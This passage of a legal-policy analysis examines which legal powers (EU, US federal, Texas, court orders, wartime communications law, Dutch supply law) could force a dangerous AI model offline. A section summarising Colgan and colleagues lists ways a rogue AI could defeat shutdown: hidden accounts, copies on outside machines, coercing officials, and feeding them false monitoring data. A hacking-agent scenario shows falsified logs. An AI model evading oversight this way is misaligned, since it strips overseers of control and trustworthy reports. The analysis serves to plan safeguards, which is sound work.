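The European Union wrote this resistance into law in 1996, after Congress tightened sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. Regulation 2271/96, usually called the Blocking Statute, forbids EU companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex. It also bars courts in the EU from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws and lets companies recover the losses they cause.

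The main limit of the EU blocking statute is that it covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex. The version that the European Commission updated in 2018 lists American measures against Cuba and Iran. It does not list the Export Control Reform Act, so a German operator could obey a letter like the one Anthropic received without breaking the statute. The Commission can add laws to the annex, but in 2018 the new annex took effect about two months after the Commission's decision, whereas the June restrictions lasted less than three weeks.

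Companies can also ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage them. Many leave a market without saying why. The EU's Court of Justice considered an unexplained withdrawal in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), in which a German network provider had cancelled an Iranian bank's telephone and internet contracts. The court held that if the evidence suggests a company was obeying listed American sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. But national judges must also consider whether forcing the company to continue the contracts would cause it disproportionate losses, and Telekom's group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

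A network provider in Frankfurt that disconnected a tenant under American pressure would be in a position similar to Telekom's. Although the statute favored Telekom's customer, the German court had to take Telekom's American business into account. The annex does not cover export orders, so a provider facing one would be at even less risk under the statute.

European law offers the least help to the people whom the June order affected. In *Fruehauf* and *Sensor*, judges had a local company to command and local goods to release. A court would have neither in the case of a French customer who lost access to a model on American servers. In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, concludes that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

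### The test case and the six facts

At a data center in Texas, an export order could require the developer to cut off foreign customers and keep its foreign staff away from the model, but the model could keep running for Americans. At data centers in Frankfurt and Abu Dhabi, an order could bar the developer from sending new versions of the weights and, under the Commerce Department's interpretation, from serving customers there. It probably could not bar an American crew from running the copies already installed, because that transfers nothing to anyone.

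Because the developer in the test case refuses, officials would have to go to court or issue a denial order, and they have never done either to halt a model.

1. **Who signs.** The Commerce Secretary signed the June letter. BIS can issue such letters itself.
2. **What comes first.** Under section 744.22, a finding of unacceptable risk that the item will reach a listed military-intelligence use. There is no need for an emergency declaration, public notice or, according to Kessler, approval from other departments.
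3. **Shortest documented time.** Three days from the release of the models to the letter, and less than seven hours from the letter to compliance.
4. **What, and of whom.** A licence requirement on sending a model, chips or technology abroad or to foreigners. It binds American companies everywhere and, in the American view, anyone who holds covered goods. It does not clearly reach the mere running of a model.
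5. **How long.** Until BIS lifts it. The June order lasted eighteen days.
6. **Who reviews.** The federal courts, but only on constitutional claims and clear excesses of power. Abroad, local courts decide whether an American order excuses a local company from its contracts.

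## Cutting electricity to a data center

The June letter to Anthropic left the company's machines running. A utility could act on the machines directly by cutting their power, without the developer's help. But American electricity law is mostly about keeping customers connected. It lets utilities and officials disconnect a customer for a limited set of reasons, hardly any of which concern how the customer uses the electricity.

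### Who may disconnect a customer

A large data center usually buys power from a local utility, or in most of Texas from a retailer that uses the local utility's wires. The utility must serve customers on published terms, called a tariff, which state regulators generally approve. A typical tariff lets the utility cut off a customer who does not pay, tampers with the meter or has dangerous wiring. A utility that disconnected a paying developer at a federal official's informal request would break its tariff. Tariffs commonly allow disconnection for a "dangerous condition". Regulators had electrical hazards in mind, so although someone might argue that the phrase covers a model hacking into hospitals, the utility's lawyers would want an order.

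Grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region, can also cause a disconnection. The largest, PJM Interconnection, covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. When supply runs short, an operator can tell utilities to cut electricity to some customers to keep the grid stable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the industry's binding standards, defines three levels of energy emergency alert. At level 3, the operator is cutting off customers who pay for uninterrupted service, or is about to. Before a level 3 alert, the corporation's standard requires the operator of the region that is short of power to turn on every available generator and call on customers who have agreed to use less.

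Load shedding can be fast and large. In the early hours of February 15, 2021, as power plants failed in a winter storm, the Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), began ordering cuts that reached 20,000 megawatts. ERCOT needed a real shortage to order the cuts, but it did not need court approval or an emergency declaration. An operator that invented a shortage to switch off one customer would violate the rules that authorize load shedding.

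Backup power may keep the computers running after a cut. A sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid. The Belfer Center reports that this happened in July 2024, when 60 Virginia data centers disconnected at the same time.

### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

The Energy Secretary now holds the emergency powers in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. He can use them in wartime, or when he determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, generating plants, power lines or fuel, "or other causes". He can then require "temporary connections of facilities" and whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity he thinks will best meet the emergency. He can act without a request or a hearing.

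The Department of Energy rarely used its Section 202(c) emergency powers until mid-2025. According to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026), it used them in response to 20 events between 2000 and June 2025, 11 of them involving weather. It then issued 43 orders and extensions in less than a year. Many stopped old power plants from retiring, and others let generators exceed their normal limits during heat or cold.

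On January 22, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators. Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm* reports that he told them to use generators at data centers, factories and shops if a blackout was near. Three days later he issued an order for Texas. According to FOX 4's *Texas winter storm* (2026), ERCOT was to make large consumers run their backup generators once it had used up its own resources. The order shows that the Department of Energy thinks section 202(c) applies to the Texas grid, most of which is otherwise outside federal electricity regulation.

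PJM came closest to asking for a power cut. On Sunday, May 17, with unusual heat forecast, it sent the Department of Energy its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) and sought an order by noon the next day. In the letter, PJM twice asks for express permission for utilities to disconnect data centers from utility power, so that the centers would switch automatically to their own generators.

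The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), which Wright signed on May 18, requires backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run when PJM calls on them, as a last resort before or during load shedding. It lets PJM call on utilities to "implement" the order but does not mention disconnection. PJM could argue that "implement" covers disconnection, but a data center owner would answer that PJM explicitly asked for that authority and the department left it out. Utility Dive reports that the order affected only large consumers with backup generation.

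Later orders followed the same pattern. Conditions during the evening peak of July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the generators, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026). The department extended that order on July 3, the day PJM asked it to.

### The October order

On October 11, 2026, PJM applied again. It forecast demand of about 111,500 megawatts for October 13, roughly 50,000 below its summer peaks. But 61,591 megawatts of generation would be out of service, much of it for autumn maintenance. Hayek (2026) reports in *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October* that PJM expected to be within 900 megawatts of its reserve margin on October 14.

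Wright signed Order No. 202-26-50 the next day, and it ran from October 13 through October 16. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026), the order directed PJM to run specified power plants and authorized PJM to call on backup generation as a last resort before or during a level 3 alert. Combs's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, describes this as a power to direct "large-load customers" to backup resources. The exemptions included generators at hospitals, emergency call centers, air traffic control and water plants, according to Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026). The order could be renewed if the emergency persisted.

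An AI developer whose site received such an instruction would lose only some diesel, because the order is meant to let the computers keep running without taking power from households. The orders are a useful precedent for a shutdown because they apply to private equipment. The May and July orders bind "PJM and backup generation resources", so the department believes it can give binding instructions about an electricity customer's own machines. Disobeying an order under this part of the Act risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, a figure that rises with inflation.

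### Whether section 202(c) covers what a customer computes

If Wright ordered the Texas utility to cut power to the developer's data halls because the model in them was dangerous, he would probably cite "other causes", a phrase his department routinely uses in its orders. Judges usually read such a phrase in light of the list it completes, and everything else on the list is a reason electricity might run short. A dangerous model does not by itself make electricity scarce.

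The Secretary's powers are also a poor fit for cutting off a data center. Congress let him require connections, generation and delivery, all of which get electricity to people who need it. He could argue that an order to deliver power to everyone except one customer is still an order about delivery, much as the government might argue under the Defense Production Act that giving someone nothing is still an allocation. That argument would have very little force without a shortage, some in a real shortage, and more if the model had caused the shortage by damaging power stations. In wartime the Secretary does not have to find a shortage, but the list of things he can order stays the same.

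In September 2026 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington read the section narrowly and vacated an order that had kept the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing. Hayek quotes the panel's description of the statute as "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop". At the hearing on May 15, S&P Global reported, the judges pressed lawyers on both sides about what counts as an energy emergency. Although the case was about a coal plant, a data center developer would quote the panel's description when challenging an order to cut its electricity.

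The developer might have to wait some time to file that brief. A challenger must first ask the department to reconsider, and can go to an appeals court only once the department has refused or has not responded for 30 days. Michigan's attorney general, Nessel (2026), used this route against a later Campbell order and also asked for a stay. The department has been slow to answer such requests. It issued one Campbell order on August 20, 2025 and received a request for rehearing on September 8. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) is dated January 21, two months after the order had expired. The September ruling came about sixteen months after the first Campbell order. A developer without power would ask for emergency relief at once, but a government willing to lose eventually could keep a legally doubtful order in place for weeks.

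### Grid security emergencies under section 215A

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in December 2015, mainly out of concern about cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses. It requires the President to identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The term covers a physical attack on the grid, or a malicious electronic act, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm that disrupts the systems the grid's reliability depends on. It also covers imminent danger of any of these events.

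The Energy Secretary may then order any emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical parts of the high-voltage grid, or of the lines serving designated defense sites. He can do so without notice or a hearing. His orders bind the reliability organisations and any "owner, user, or operator" of that infrastructure. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and he can reissue it if the President finds in writing that the emergency continues. A utility that obeys does not violate the Act or the reliability standards by doing so. No President had used the section by the end of 2025.

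Section 215A suits a shutdown much better than section 202(c), because it allows "emergency measures" without listing which kinds. If the Texas model is breaking into power companies' control systems, the President can cite an electronic attack on the grid, and the Secretary could plausibly order the utility to disconnect the data halls where the attack originates. The Secretary would not have to decide whether a data center is a "user" of the high-voltage grid, because the utility owns part of that grid and can open the breaker.

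The developer's best argument would be that the attack was not "malicious". Congress was thinking of hostile governments and hackers, and when a model attacks a utility while pursuing a task its owner set, there may be no malicious person behind it. A judge might give more weight to the harm than to anyone's state of mind, but no court has considered the question.

The bigger limit is that officials could use section 215A because of what a customer computes only when the computing endangers the grid. The section would not apply if the same model attacked hospitals or banks and left power companies alone.

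### The regulator's October decisions

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity and interstate transmission, while states largely regulate retail service. In 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve emergency measures for coping with data centers. FERC ruled on October 9, three days before the Energy Department's order.

According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*, FERC approved a registry of customers that demand 50 megawatts or more, which will record each site's location, supply arrangements and how fast its demand will grow. FERC rejected a plan that would have let new large customers connect without bringing matching generation if they agreed to have their power curtailed as an emergency approached. It found that the plan would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and appeared to discriminate against large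 customers.

The rejection of PJM's plan concerned a standing market rule, so it does not decide what the Energy Secretary can do in an emergency. It does suggest that a federally regulated grid company would have difficulty cutting off data centers on its own initiative, because the plan was rejected even though it applied to customers who had accepted its terms.

A narrower form of consent remains possible. Mondaq's *FERC Clears The Way For Co-Location* explains that in December 2025 FERC told PJM to create transmission services for customers beside power plants who are willing and able to limit their use of the grid. These customers agree in advance to interruptions, but only to meet the grid's needs. A regulator would have to approve a clause allowing interruption for dangerous computing, and none has.

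### Texas

The test case's American halls are in Texas, which has gone further than most states. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, sets rules for customers that demand 75 megawatts or more. Those connecting after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during load shedding. The law also provides for ERCOT to have large customers with backup generators run them or reduce demand when an emergency is near and it has used its other options.

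Press coverage called the cutoff equipment a "kill switch", and it does let a utility remotely cut power to a large site without affecting the neighbours. But the law allows its use only during an electricity shortage. If the utility had to shed load, the developer's site could lawfully be among the first disconnected. That would help officials who wanted the model off, but only until the shortage ended. At other times, the utility would have no legal ground to disconnect the halls. Halls that connected before 2026, or that draw less than 75 megawatts, might not have the equipment at all.

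Abbott's pause of August 2026 covered new connections and left running sites alone, so it would not affect the developer's halls either.

The Texas statute best suited to a dangerous model is the Texas Disaster Act, rather than an electricity law. It lets the governor declare a state of disaster, and its definition of disaster includes a "cybersecurity event". During a disaster, he can commandeer or use private property if he finds it necessary, with compensation. He might commandeer the data halls, or the utility equipment that feeds them, and have the power turned off. A declaration lasts 30 days unless he renews it, and the legislature can end it. The act's wording seems to allow such a shutdown, but Texas has not used it on a data center. The developer would argue that federal law on interstate commerce or free speech bars the shutdown.

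### Why a power cut is a weak backstop

Colgan and colleagues published the most detailed study of this question in October 2026. They confine themselves to American law and to "loss of control", a term they take from RAND, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI and the consequences could be catastrophic. They set out six responses, each cruder than the one before:

1. The developer, or the company using the model, detects the problem. The system may hide what it is doing, or nobody may be watching closely.
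2. The developer or a cloud provider cuts the system's network access and cancels its passwords. It may have accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may be running on machines it does not control.
4. The data center operator shuts down the site. It may refuse, be out of reach, or have had its own systems compromised. A court order can deal with a refusal but takes time.
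5. Authorities make network companies disconnect the site. They must reach every one, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested, or both.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the site running, or the system may be using computers abroad.

Colgan and colleagues put cutting electricity last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. Officials would need it only if the earlier responses failed. The researchers give four reasons this might happen: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, attackers or the AI itself have compromised the developer's systems, or people cannot agree quickly enough that something has gone wrong. A capable AI system could cause all four. It might persuade or coerce the people who would order the shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data to hide the need for it.

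In one scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The agent gives the firm falsified logs, and the model's original developer has no control over the adapted version. Officials know where the agent is running but have no quick lawful way to turn it off.

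The pessimistic conclusion is a little less certain in that story because the agent had gained access to utilities. If that access threatened the systems that keep the grid stable, the President could declare a grid security emergency, and the Secretary could order a disconnection the same day. If the agent had reached only a utility's billing department, the President probably could not declare one. Officials may not know which systems the agent reached until well into the investigation, and by then they may have found an easier way to stop it.

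One of the five ways a power cut could fail, according to the study, is that officials may not know where the model is running. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a dangerous copy could be in many more places, most of them smaller and harder to notice. PJM's new registry will help with large sites, but it starts at 50 megawatts, and a capable agent could run in a modest rented hall on much less. The registry also lists buildings, while an official needs to know which tenant is running the model and in which hall.

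The legal and institutional uncertainties are harder to fix. Every institution that can cut power quickly has a duty to keep it on except in a short list of circumstances, and none is responsible for judging AI systems. A grid operator can measure a power shortage but has no way to assess whether a model has escaped control, and its engineers would reasonably refuse to guess. The U.S. Energy Department has national laboratories and AI specialists, but the emergency powers it uses most depend on the state of the grid.

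The Energy Department can issue emergency orders quickly. On September 1, 2026, it issued one on the day PJM applied, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). If Congress added dangerous computing to the reasons for an order, officials could presumably act as fast. They would still have to show a judge afterwards that the danger was real.

Even then, the utility would often be the wrong company to order. The building's operator controls both the grid supply and the backup generators, and can cut power to one hall without affecting a bank next door. If the dispute goes to court, as Colgan and colleagues expect, an order naming the operator would do more than one naming the utility.

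None of these laws helps in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi, where disconnection depends on local law, including Europe's own rules for electricity crises.

### The six facts

| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A | Texas's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signs** | The Energy Secretary | The President identifies the emergency; the Energy Secretary signs the order | ERCOT instructs, and the utility disconnects |
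| **What comes first** | A finding of an electricity emergency, or a war | A written finding of an attack on the grid, a solar storm, or imminent danger of either | A shortage that requires load shedding |
| **Shortest documented time** | Same day as the application | No order by the end of 2025 | No documented cut to a data center |
| **What, and of whom** | Connections, generation and delivery, by grid operators, utilities and, in the department's view, owners of backup generators | Measures to protect the grid, by its owners, users and operators | Cutting customers of 75 megawatts or more that connected after 2025 |
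| **How long** | Up to 90 days for orders that may conflict with environmental rules, renewable | Up to 15 days, renewable | Until the shortage ends |
| **Who reviews** | The department on rehearing, then a federal appeals court | The same | State regulators and courts |

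## Court orders, communications law and the President's own authority

If officials find that no supply, sanctions, export or electricity statute covers the Texas copy of the model, Colgan and colleagues expect them to seek a court order. An old communications law might also allow a shutdown, mostly in wartime. The President could also order the shutdown on his own authority and leave the company to sue.

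### A restraining order without warning

A temporary restraining order is an emergency court order that lasts only until both sides can argue. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can issue one without notice to the other side if sworn, specific facts show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before that side can respond. The government's lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and the reasons it should not be required. In the test case, the developer already knows that officials want it to stop, so the best reason for secrecy is the risk that the developer would copy the model elsewhere before the court could act.

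The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for another 14 for good cause. The company can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. A preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends, requires notice to the other side.

To get either order, the government must show that it will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favor it. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough. An order is therefore hard to get against a model that has alarmed its testers but hurt nobody. Delay also counts against the party seeking the order. In July 2026 a judge refused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a restraining order against a Minnesota law, partly because it had waited nearly three months to sue, Techdirt reported. If officials negotiate with a developer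 for weeks before going to court, its lawyers will probably cite rulings like that one.

### Which laws let the government sue

The government needs a legal claim to go to court, even when there is a danger. The best-tested claim is in section 1345 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Injunctions against fraud*), which lets the Attorney General sue to stop someone who is committing, or about to commit, mail, wire or bank fraud or certain related crimes. A separate statute does the same for illegal wiretapping.

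Section 1345 does not list ordinary hacking among the offences that courts can stop by injunction. In *Assuring Authority for Courts to Shut Down Botnets*, Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, warned that courts may therefore lack power to issue injunctions against computer attacks that involve none of the listed offences. The department wanted Congress to add attacks on 100 or more computers, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Recommendation 4.5.3* (2022) contained similar language. PolicyRisk's copy of the section, *Injunctions against fraud*, updated in April 2026, still lists no general hacking offence.

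The Attorney General could probably sue under section 1345 over a model that tricks people into paying fake consulting fees, but might not be able to use the section against one that only hacks into hospitals. Even the fraud case is open to challenge, because the section applies to a *person* who is breaking the law, and fraud requires intent. A developer that knows what its model is doing and keeps it running comes close to meeting that requirement, though no court has decided the question.

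The hospitals may have a better claim than the Attorney General. The main hacking statute, the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, lets victims with serious enough losses sue for an injunction. Microsoft used it in February 2010 to get a restraining order against the unknown operators of Waledac, a spam network. Government bodies can also sue under the statute, so the federal government could do so if the model had broken into one of its agencies.

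The government could also seek an injunction without relying on a statute. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a national rail strike because the strike obstructed interstate commerce and the mail. Government lawyers would certainly cite *Debs* if a model were disabling networks across the country. Modern judges might hesitate to apply it, since the same reasoning would let the government sue over almost anything.

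Congress has given regulators more direct powers over other hazards. Perez describes how the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by its own order in March 2019, three days after the second crash. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue an order lasting up to 60 days against dangerous air pollution when suing first is not practicable. Such an order might shut down a data center's gas turbines if their exhaust were poisoning people nearby, but no agency has equivalent authority over the computing itself.

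### Coreflood, hour by hour

Coreflood was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. By 2008 it had infected some 378,000 machines, including hospital computers, and its operators used it to steal bank passwords. The government filed its civil complaint against 13 unknown defendants on April 11, 2011 (Krebs on Security, 2011), and the judge signed the restraining order the next day.

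That same day, agents seized five control servers under search warrants and put two substitute servers online, according to the U.S. government's *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Whenever an infected computer in the United States called in for instructions, a substitute server sent it a command to stop running the criminals' program. By April 22, daily calls from American machines had fallen by nearly 90 percent.

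The court order was only partly responsible for Coreflood's decline. Calls from foreign machines fell by more than 75 percent, although the order did not apply abroad and nobody was sending those machines the stop command. Seizing the servers had also prevented Coreflood from updating itself, so antivirus companies could catch up with it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size of International Botnet*, the court then granted a preliminary injunction that let the FBI and the U.S. Marshals keep the substitute server running.

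One day is therefore a realistic time from complaint to order, not counting the prior investigation. But the Coreflood defendants never appeared in court. An AI developer's lawyers would call the judge within the hour, and they would have a much stronger case than the Coreflood defendants had.

If the developer defied the order, contempt fines might take time to work. Ordering the building's operator to cut the power would be quicker. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order making a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, although the company had done nothing wrong. Ordering an operator to open a circuit breaker would impose a similar burden.

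Agents could also skip the civil lawsuit and get a warrant to seize the machines, if they had probable cause to think that someone had used them in a crime. If the agents aren't careful, the seizure can also shut down other people's computers. In April 2009 the FBI, investigating a telephone fraud, took the servers from Core IP Networks, a data center in Dallas. The company said that nearly 50 businesses lost their email and data, and a judge refused to make the FBI return one customer's machines.

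### Florida's attempt

State attorneys general can sue under consumer-protection laws much broader than section 1345. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had sold ChatGPT deceptively and negligently. On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar the company from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

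A state case can be slow. OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, and a judge sent it back (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction only as a request by the state.

The Florida motion's reach is also doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI models* notes that the state law behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", but OpenAI trains its models elsewhere. Texas has a similar consumer law, and its attorney general would not have that problem with data halls in Texas.

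### Closing a "station" or a "facility"

People who talk about a presidential internet switch usually mean the power in 47 U.S.C. § 606, part of the Communications Act of 1934. Two clauses of that section matter here, and they have different triggers.

**Subsection (c), on radio,** applies when the President proclaims war or the threat of war, but a proclamation of a national emergency, public peril or disaster is also enough. The President can then suspend the rules for any device "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". Every running computer emits some, and according to a Reason commentary, the clause gives the President control over the country's whole electronic regulatory system.

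The power to *close* is much narrower. It covers radio stations, and other devices only if they would be useful as navigational aids more than five miles away. Congress added the navigation wording in 1951, when it worried about enemy aircraft homing in on American transmitters. A data center is neither a radio station nor such a device. The President could close a satellite dish or microwave link on its roof, but most large sites connect by fiber-optic cable.

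Subsection (d) lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment, but only during a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added it in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. A report to Congress on the bill explained that a similar power from the First World War had lapsed.

Whether a data center qualifies depends on the Act's definition of wire communication, which includes the equipment and services incidental to sending signals by cable. The building's routers and fiber lines fit that definition well, but its processors fit poorly because the transmission is incidental to the computing. Officials could therefore probably cut the building off from its network in wartime, but would have a hard time using the clause to turn off the machines.

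The wartime clause thus applies in fewer situations but grants more useful powers. During the 2026 war with Iran, a President could easily have proclaimed the necessary state of war, and a judge would have been reluctant to contradict him. The penalty is a weak deterrent, since a company that disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000 unless it intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Its executives could go to prison for a year.

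The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, can issue emergency directives quickly, but they bind only federal civilian agencies. In December 2020, after hackers compromised SolarWinds network software, CISA ordered those agencies to disconnect the affected products immediately. It could order them to stop using the developer's model, but it could only advise a hospital to do so.

### The President without a statute

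In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened to close the steel mills. Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize them, citing his powers as President and commander in chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a President's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

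Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He sorted presidential action by its relation to what Congress has done:

1. **Congress has authorised it.** The President's power is at its greatest. An order closing a foreign-owned data hall under the sanctions law would belong here, as would an allocation of processors during a real shortage.
2. **Congress has been silent.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory. An order to stop an American company's dangerous model, citing no statute, would probably start here. Bills on AI shutdowns have stalled, but a stalled bill isn't a refusal.
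3. **Congress has opposed it.** The President's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if Congress had no right to interfere. Jackson put the steel seizure here, because Congress had provided other ways of dealing with strikes and had rejected a seizure power in 1947. An order that blocked an American site's exports of information, which the sanctions law protects, would probably fall here too.

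A stop order's category could change quickly. If Congress debated a shutdown power and voted it down, the developer would argue that the order had moved from the second category to the third. Taking over and running the site would also be legally riskier than stopping it, because Congress let the general requisition power lapse.

### Compensation and free speech

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. This rarely prevents a shutdown, because the usual remedy is money afterwards. The amount depends largely on what officials do. If they occupy the data halls and use the machines, the government will almost certainly have to pay. A ban on using the machines is closer to the wartime closure of gold mines, whose owners got nothing. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically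 a taking.

A grave emergency further weakens a claim for compensation. In 1941 the Army blew up oil depots in Manila to keep Japanese forces from using them, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the owners had no right to compensation. Courts might also deny compensation to a developer if officials destroyed its processors to stop an attack in progress.

Free speech is a more serious obstacle because it can block the order itself. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially skeptical of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone has heard it. In June 1971 the government got a temporary order against the *New York Times* over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court 15 days later. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but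 dropped the case after others published similar material.

A model that explains how to build a weapon is somewhat like the magazine, but one that is breaking into hospitals is not. The government's most useful precedent against the second kind of model is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York officials wanted to close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure, because it was aimed at conduct that had nothing to do with books. The government could rely on this ruling to defend an order that described the hacking and did not mention the model's opinions. Florida's request is much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it covers the development of *any* model, including ones that have harmed nobody.

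Developers also cannot count on the free-speech objection. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

### Acting first and litigating later

Some people think these legal limits matter less than they seem to, because in a bad enough emergency officials would shut the data centers down and leave the legal arguments for later. Colgan and colleagues accept that this might happen in a civilizational emergency. Presidents have acted before their legal authority was settled. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in 1861 and got Congress's approval two years later. Truman's seizure of the steel mills took effect within hours and lasted 55 days, even though it was illegal.

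Losing in court does not necessarily stop the government. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked the Interior Department's six-month halt to deepwater drilling as too sweeping. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and, as Perez recounts, an appeals court held that this was not contempt. A data center shutdown may need to last only a few days to achieve its purpose, so even a quick ruling against the government could come too late to help the developer.

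The claim is probably right as a prediction about extreme cases. It is a poor plan for the test case, in which the danger is serious but a judge might reasonably doubt it. Somebody has to carry out the order, and the building's operator will probably wait for a judge because no statute shields it from the tenant's lawsuit. Officials could send armed agents instead, but the agents would need a warrant or a good reason for not having one.

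Officials once risked personal liability too. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on the President's instructions, because the instructions went further than the statute. Courts have since made such suits much harder to win, so fear of damages deters officials less than it did.

Getting a court order can also be faster than the argument assumes. The Coreflood judge took a day, and judges can hear emergency applications by telephone at night, so officials with solid evidence of hacking or fraud would lose little time by asking first. Officials are most tempted to skip the court when their evidence is thin or no statute fits, which is also when they are most likely to be wrong.

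### The six facts

| | Court order | Section 606(c), radio | Section 606(d), wires | President alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signs** | A federal judge, at the request of the Attorney General or a victim | The President | The President | The President |
| **What comes first** | Sworn facts showing likely irreparable harm, and a law that allows the suit | Proclamation of a national emergency, disaster, war or threat of war | Proclamation of a state or threat of war | No set finding |
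| **Shortest documented time** | One day from complaint to order (Coreflood) | Three days from Pearl Harbor to an order on the control of radio stations | No closure of a data center | Hours (the steel mills) |
| **What, and of whom** | Ending the unlawful conduct, by the developer and those who knowingly help it; an operator can also have to assist | Closing radio stations and some navigational devices | Closing wire facilities, probably including a site's network links | Anything the President will risk, though courts may refuse to enforce it |
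| **How long** | 14 days, extendable, then until the case ends under a preliminary injunction | No fixed limit on a closure | Until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress ends it sooner | Until a court or Congress stops it |
| **Who reviews** | The same judge, then an appeals court | Federal courts | Federal courts | Federal courts |

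## Emergency supply and requisition laws in European states

American orders do not bind the Frankfurt operator, so if the developer refuses to stop its model there, a European authority has to act, usually a national government. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Outside its rules on AI and cybersecurity, the EU has few crisis powers over companies, and these are mostly for keeping goods moving. For example, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, lets the European Commission ask companies to prioritize crisis-related orders.

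The Netherlands, Germany, France and Ireland have four of Europe's largest data-center markets, in Amsterdam, Frankfurt, Paris and Dublin. Most of these countries' emergency laws are meant to keep supplies available, so an official who wants to use one to shut down a data center has to explain what supplies the shutdown would help maintain.

### The Netherlands: orders about how goods are used

The Dutch Goods Availability Act has some of the broadest wording in Europe. Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the original text in the official journal of statutes, defines goods as all property, movable or immovable, tangible or intangible. That would cover a building and its processors, and probably a model's weights. Any minister can issue an order if the Minister of Economic Affairs agrees. The order binds whoever owns, possesses or uses the goods, and it can:

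- forbid changes to the goods, their condition, their location or the way someone uses them, unless the minister gives written permission;
- require specified changes to any of these, or make the holder let officials carry them out;
- forbid anyone to consume or process the goods without permission;
- require proper maintenance.

The power to require changes in how property is used looks suitable for a shutdown. A data hall is property and running a model is a way of using it, so an order to stop running the model changes that use.

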